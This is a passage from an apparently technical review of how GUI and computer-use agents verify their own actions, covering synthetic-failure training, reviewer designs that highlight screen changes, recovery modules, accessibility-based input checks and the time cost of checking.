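|---|---|
| The expected change and no other | Continue |
| No change | Wait and look again, then retry once if repeating the action is harmless |
| A different control responded | Undo the effect and aim again |
| The expected change, but also damage elsewhere | Undo the action and redo it more carefully |
| The same failure after a retry | Take another route, such as a menu or keyboard shortcut |

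Comparing the screen before and after an action can miss small changes. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked next to the 2, and a thin text cursor appeared there, but the model reviewing the click detected no change and reported a failure. The agent clicked four times, the reviewing model wrongly reported a failure each time, and the agent failed the task.

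In another of their examples, an agent typed a course into the Wednesday 12:00 slot of a timetable. The text appeared in the right cell, but the same action deleted text from other cells. The reviewing model checked only the target cell and approved the result.

The screen can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's action. If the taskbar clock advances a minute after a dropped click, a crude comparison of the before and after screenshots will find a difference, and the agent may conclude that the click registered.

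### Training on synthetic failures

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent called VeriGUI to check in every reply whether its last action worked. The model compares the new screenshot with the change it had predicted, then chooses its next action and predicts what that will change.

Recordings of successful tasks contain few failures to learn from, so the researchers made synthetic failures. They paired the screenshot from before an action with a history that listed the action as already done. The action then appears to have had no effect, and the model should report "no change" and try a corrected action.

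The model first learned by imitating worked examples, 70% of them successes and 30% synthetic failures. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model gave six answers to each input and the training favoured the answers with higher rewards. Part of the reward depended on the model's verdict on its previous action:

| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | +1 |
| Reports a failure, but the action worked | −0.5 |
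| Reports success, but the action failed | −2 |

Under these rewards, a model should claim success only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the action worked. If *p* is the probability that it worked, the average reward is *p* − 2(1 − *p*) for claiming success and (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* for reporting a failure, and these are equal when *p* is 2/3. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 1/2.

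The unequal penalties may matter less than their sizes suggest, because the training method rescales the rewards within each group of six answers by how much they vary. If the six answers differ only in their verdicts, the rescaled rewards are the same whether a wrong verdict loses 2 points or half a point. The size matters only when the answers also differ in other ways, such as the action chosen. Zhang and colleagues didn't test equal penalties, so it isn't clear whether penalizing false claims of success more heavily helped.

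The table shows results for the version with 3 billion parameters. The first two columns of percentages come from tests in which the previous action had failed.

| Training | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery action | Completed simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Imitation, successes only | 30.4% | 29.7% | 10.0% |
| Imitation, with synthetic failures | 26.5% | 45.5% | 13.3% |
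| The same, then reinforcement learning | 24.3% | 51.1% | 16.7% |

Training only on successful runs made the model better at tasks but worse at recovering. This gives some support to Bang and colleagues' suspicion about training on runs that only move forward.

Reinforcement learning improved recovery only when the reward covered the check as well as the action. With a reward for the action alone, the model chose a correct recovery action 44.9% of the time, no better than before reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for the check's verdict raised this to 48.1%, and adding one for accurately predicting the action's effect raised it to 51.1%.

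These tests closely resemble the training data, since every failure in them leaves the screen unchanged. Real misclicks often land on another control and change something. VeriGUI has only two verdicts, "success" and "no change", and neither accurately describes a click that opened the wrong menu. In the simulated tasks, too, a wrong action returns the agent to the same screen and never does damage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out unintended navigation, partly completed changes and crashes.

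The 7-billion-parameter version of the agent also outperformed its starting model on live software with no injected faults. It completed 25.1% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 14.9% for the starting model. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, the scores were 59.7% and 47.0%. The training therefore helps outside the simulation, but these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from checking, because the starting model also hadn't received the ordinary phone examples that made up most of the training.

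### Training on agents' own mistakes

Bu and colleagues, who built GUI-RobustEval, collected real failures for their training data. Three agents attempted 20,000 tasks, four times each. Software then extended these attempts over 32 rounds. It replayed successful runs up to a point where the agent's next action was often wrong and let the agent continue, which exposed new mistakes. It also replayed failed runs up to the error and had an agent try to recover, with advice from other attempts at the same task.

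Judge models removed the incorrect steps so that the trained model would learn the corrections but not the mistakes. The final set had 800,000 steps, a tenth of which showed an agent reflecting on an error.

RoTS-32B, the larger of the two resulting models, recognized 58.8% of the mistakes in GUI-RobustEval. When it took control five steps after a mistake, it finished 33.2% of tasks. It recognized fewer mistakes than Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the agents that supplied the runs, but recovered about as often. It also completed more ordinary OSWorld tasks, 47.4% compared with 35.2%.

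A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the value of the corrections. The researchers kept the training data at 100,000 steps and changed only where the steps came from.

| Training data | Recognized the mistake | Finished the task after a mistake | Completed OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps recorded by people, no corrections | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| The same, with 10% people's corrections | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
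| The same, with 10% agents' corrections | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| All steps from agents, 10% corrections | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training the model on corrections of agents' mistakes nearly doubled the share of tasks it finished after an error, while training it on the same number of corrections of people's mistakes helped little. Bu and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn from the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. But the two sets came from different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

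When the researchers raised the share of corrections from 10% to 30%, the OSWorld score fell from 21.4% to 14.8%, below the score with no corrections at all. Even at 10%, the trained agents sometimes reflected too much and wasted steps. VeriGUI did best with 30% failures in its training data. Raising that to 50% made its ordinary steps less accurate and did not improve recovery. The best share seems to depend on the data, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

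### Showing a reviewer what changed

Training isn't the only option. Many agents use separate model calls to plan, act and review, and a developer can improve the review without changing the model. In the ordinary version that Ma and colleagues used as their baseline, the reviewer receives plain screenshots from before and after the action, together with a description of its purpose. It then chooses one of three outcomes:

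- *A*: the action succeeded or made progress.
- *B*: the action failed because of a grounding error.
- *C*: the action failed because it was the wrong action.

None of these outcomes fits a click that never arrived or a program that is still loading. The reviewer has to attribute the failure to the agent's aim or choice of action, so it may tell the agent to aim again when the agent only needed to wait. The researchers' published reviewing instructions for their own method also let the reviewer assume success when a correct click would have no visible effect, such as a click that chooses a colour before drawing. This avoids some false alarms but could leave a dropped click undetected.

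Their method, published in August 2026, keeps the three outcomes but splits the review in two. Software first compares the screenshots pixel by pixel, draws numbered boxes around the areas that changed and marks where the agent clicked. The model then describes each change and discards unrelated ones, such as the clock updating. It isn't told the purpose of the click at this stage, which makes it less likely to report a change just because the click was meant to cause one. In a separate call, the model is given the purpose and decides whether the remaining changes achieved it.

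People who checked the reviewers' verdicts in GUI-Owl-32B's runs on OSWorld found that the ordinary reviewer was right 80.4% of the time and the new one 87.5%. Task success rose from 37.8% to 44.9%, averaged over three runs. Across four models, the average gain was 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld and 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena. In the examples above, the new reviewer detected the text cursor and the deleted cells, and the agent undid the damage to the timetable.

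The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Review method | GUI-Owl-32B's success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Plain screenshots, one judgement | 37.9% |
| Boxes around changes, one judgement | 38.1% |
| Two-part review, no boxes | 42.1% |
| Two-part review with boxes | 44.8% |
| The same, but with the purpose revealed at the start | 43.5% |
| The same, but with the final verdict based on descriptions alone | 34.3% |

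Pointing out the changes to the reviewer made almost no difference unless it also had to describe them before judging the action. This two-part review uses an extra model call, which might have helped by itself. But the version in the last row also made two calls and did worse than the ordinary reviewer, so an extra call alone isn't enough. Every version had a reviewer, so the experiment shows that a better check helps, but not how much checking helps compared with no checking.

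Even a reviewer that is right 87.5% of the time could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5% of actions fail and that the reviewer is equally accurate on failed and successful actions. Out of 1,000 actions, it would flag about 44 of the 50 failures but also about 119 of the 950 successes, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. Ma and colleagues don't report false alarms separately, so the real share could be higher or lower. If most alarms are false, an agent should check the screen again after an alarm before it repeats anything.

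The new reviewer also misinterpreted some results. An agent had to export a picture as "export.jpg" but didn't clear the old text properly, so the name became "export.jpg.jpg". The reviewer detected the extra ".jpg" but attributed it to the system and classified it as harmless.

In another run, the agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide but dragged some text instead. The reviewer correctly reported the failure, but the agent never undid the drag and later saved the slide with the layout still wrong.

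### A recovery module that needs no training

Liu and colleagues built a recovery module to go with AndroidReality and tested it on GUI-Owl-7B. Before each action, the module prompts the agent's own model to check whether the agent is repeating itself, whether the last action had its intended effect, whether something such as a pop-up is in the way, and whether the screen still belongs to the task. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" about whether the last action had its intended effect. If it answers "no", the module starts a short recovery session and prompts the model to achieve the same effect in another way.

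One rule in the module starts recovery after several identical steps in a row, whatever the model has answered. In one run, the agent had to move an X across a grid with on-screen arrow buttons, but its taps kept missing the Right button. After three identical taps, the rule stopped the loop, and the agent chose a different target and finished the task.

The module reduced failed tasks from 60 to 50 out of 116 with faults, and from 44 to 35 without them. The faults therefore accounted for 16 extra failures without the module and 15 with it. The module seems to have corrected mistakes that the agent makes even without faults, but did not seem to make the agent much more resistant to the faults.

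The test doesn't show how much the effect check contributed. The module's four questions worked together, and the results combine all types of fault, although only about a quarter of the tasks had dropped, delayed or blocked actions. The researchers also ran each task only once, so some of the improvement could be chance. Their main results imply 42 failures without faults, not 44. If the two figures come from separate runs, they suggest the count can shift by a couple of tasks without any change to the agent.

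The module also gives the agent more computation. It adds a model call before every action, and the recovery sessions add further calls and actions. Without the module, the same agent might also have failed less often if it had reasoned for longer. A fairer comparison would give the unassisted agent the same number of extra calls without asking it about the effects of its actions.

The module was tested only on GUI-Owl-7B, so it is unclear whether it would help other models. GUI-Owl-7B rarely recognized its own mistakes in GUI-RobustEval, so prompting it to check could help a lot. But the module relies on the model's ability to read the screen, and a model that mistakes the Company field for the Phone field when typing may make the same mistake when checking. A stronger model might check more accurately but have fewer mistakes left to catch.

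### What an input tool can confirm

All of these checks rely on screenshots, but an input tool can sometimes confirm the result directly. After typing, it can try to read the field through the operating system's accessibility interface, which screen readers also use, and compare the contents with the requested text. The tool returns "verified" if they match and "unverified", ideally with the reason, if they don't or if it can't read the field. For a click, a tool may be able to check which control is under the pointer, or whether a checkbox is now ticked.

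This can reveal typing errors that don't show in a screenshot. If the tool also reports which field has focus, the agent can tell whether its text was lost or went into the wrong field.

A harness usually can't confirm each key press and click, because ordinary programs don't record input the way CUA-AutoDebug's test application does.

An input can succeed and still be marked "unverified". Some programs share little through the accessibility interface, password fields usually hide their contents, and a website may reformat a phone number as soon as someone types it. If the agent treats every unverified result as a failure, it may type the same text twice.

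Checking the screen after an action can confirm that a field contains "1000", but not that 1000 was the right price or that the server saved it. After a false "Saved" message like those in BreakingWeb, the field would still contain the right text.

### What checking costs

VeriGUI's checks made each step 75% slower for the smaller model and 86% slower for the larger one. Whole runs took only 26% and 29% longer, because they had fewer steps. On OSWorld, the two-part review added 31% to the time per step but only 16% to the time per task. Both methods made up for part of the time they added, probably by preventing some repeated actions.

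Checking the screen after every action also prevents the agent from grouping actions. Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effect of this with GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting on 50 OSWorld tasks. They compared letting the model send several actions in a response with limiting it to one and requiring a screenshot before the next.

| Mean per task | Grouped actions | One action at a time |
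|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Time | 127 s | 183 s |
| Rounds of action and screenshot | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Individual actions | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Each extra round took about 6 seconds, and the additional screenshots didn't improve the score. Checking may still be useful. The experiment forced the model to take screenshots but didn't require it to compare them with a stated expectation. When the model was free to group actions, it could still take a screenshot whenever it judged one necessary. The researchers had also corrected the input faults they found in their own software, so there were probably few lost or altered actions to catch.

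A comparison of two similar settings for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had mixed results. At maximum reasoning, grouping actions raised the score from 85.6% to 89.6% and cut the time from 606 to 444 seconds. At high reasoning, grouping lowered the score from 81.6% to 79.6% and raised the time from 305 to 358 seconds. Kimi could put several actions into one block of code even in the ungrouped setting, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of checking the screen after every action.

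### When a check is worth its time

If time is the only concern, a check is worthwhile when

*failure rate* × *share of failures caught* × *time saved per failure caught* > *time per check*

If a check takes 6 seconds, 2% of actions fail and the check catches 80% of those failures, each caught failure must save at least 375 seconds (6 ÷ 0.016) to make up for the time spent checking. GPT-6 Astra's tasks took about two minutes on average, so even restarting a task would usually take less time than that. For an agent that fails on 10% of its actions, the break-even point falls to 75 seconds. False alarms raise it in both cases because the agent spends time investigating actions that worked.

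A reliable agent can therefore save time by grouping actions that are easy to undo, such as filling in several fields of a form, and checking them all at the end. An agent that often misses should use smaller groups. Agents should check their work before saving, closing or submitting anything, since mistakes are usually easiest to fix before then. In the slide example, the agent should have undone its drag before saving the file.

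When an action can't be undone, the six seconds a check takes matter much less than the harm it could prevent. An effect check happens after the click, too late to prevent a payment to the wrong person, so the agent also needs to check beforehand. It should end the group of actions, take a new screenshot, and confirm the recipient, the amount and the position of the button. Then it should send the click as a separate action.

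If the screen doesn't change after a click, the agent should look for other evidence that the click worked before trying again. For a payment, it can check the account's list of payments, and for an email, the Sent folder. If the payment isn't listed, it may still be processing, so the agent should wait or ask the user before it risks paying twice.
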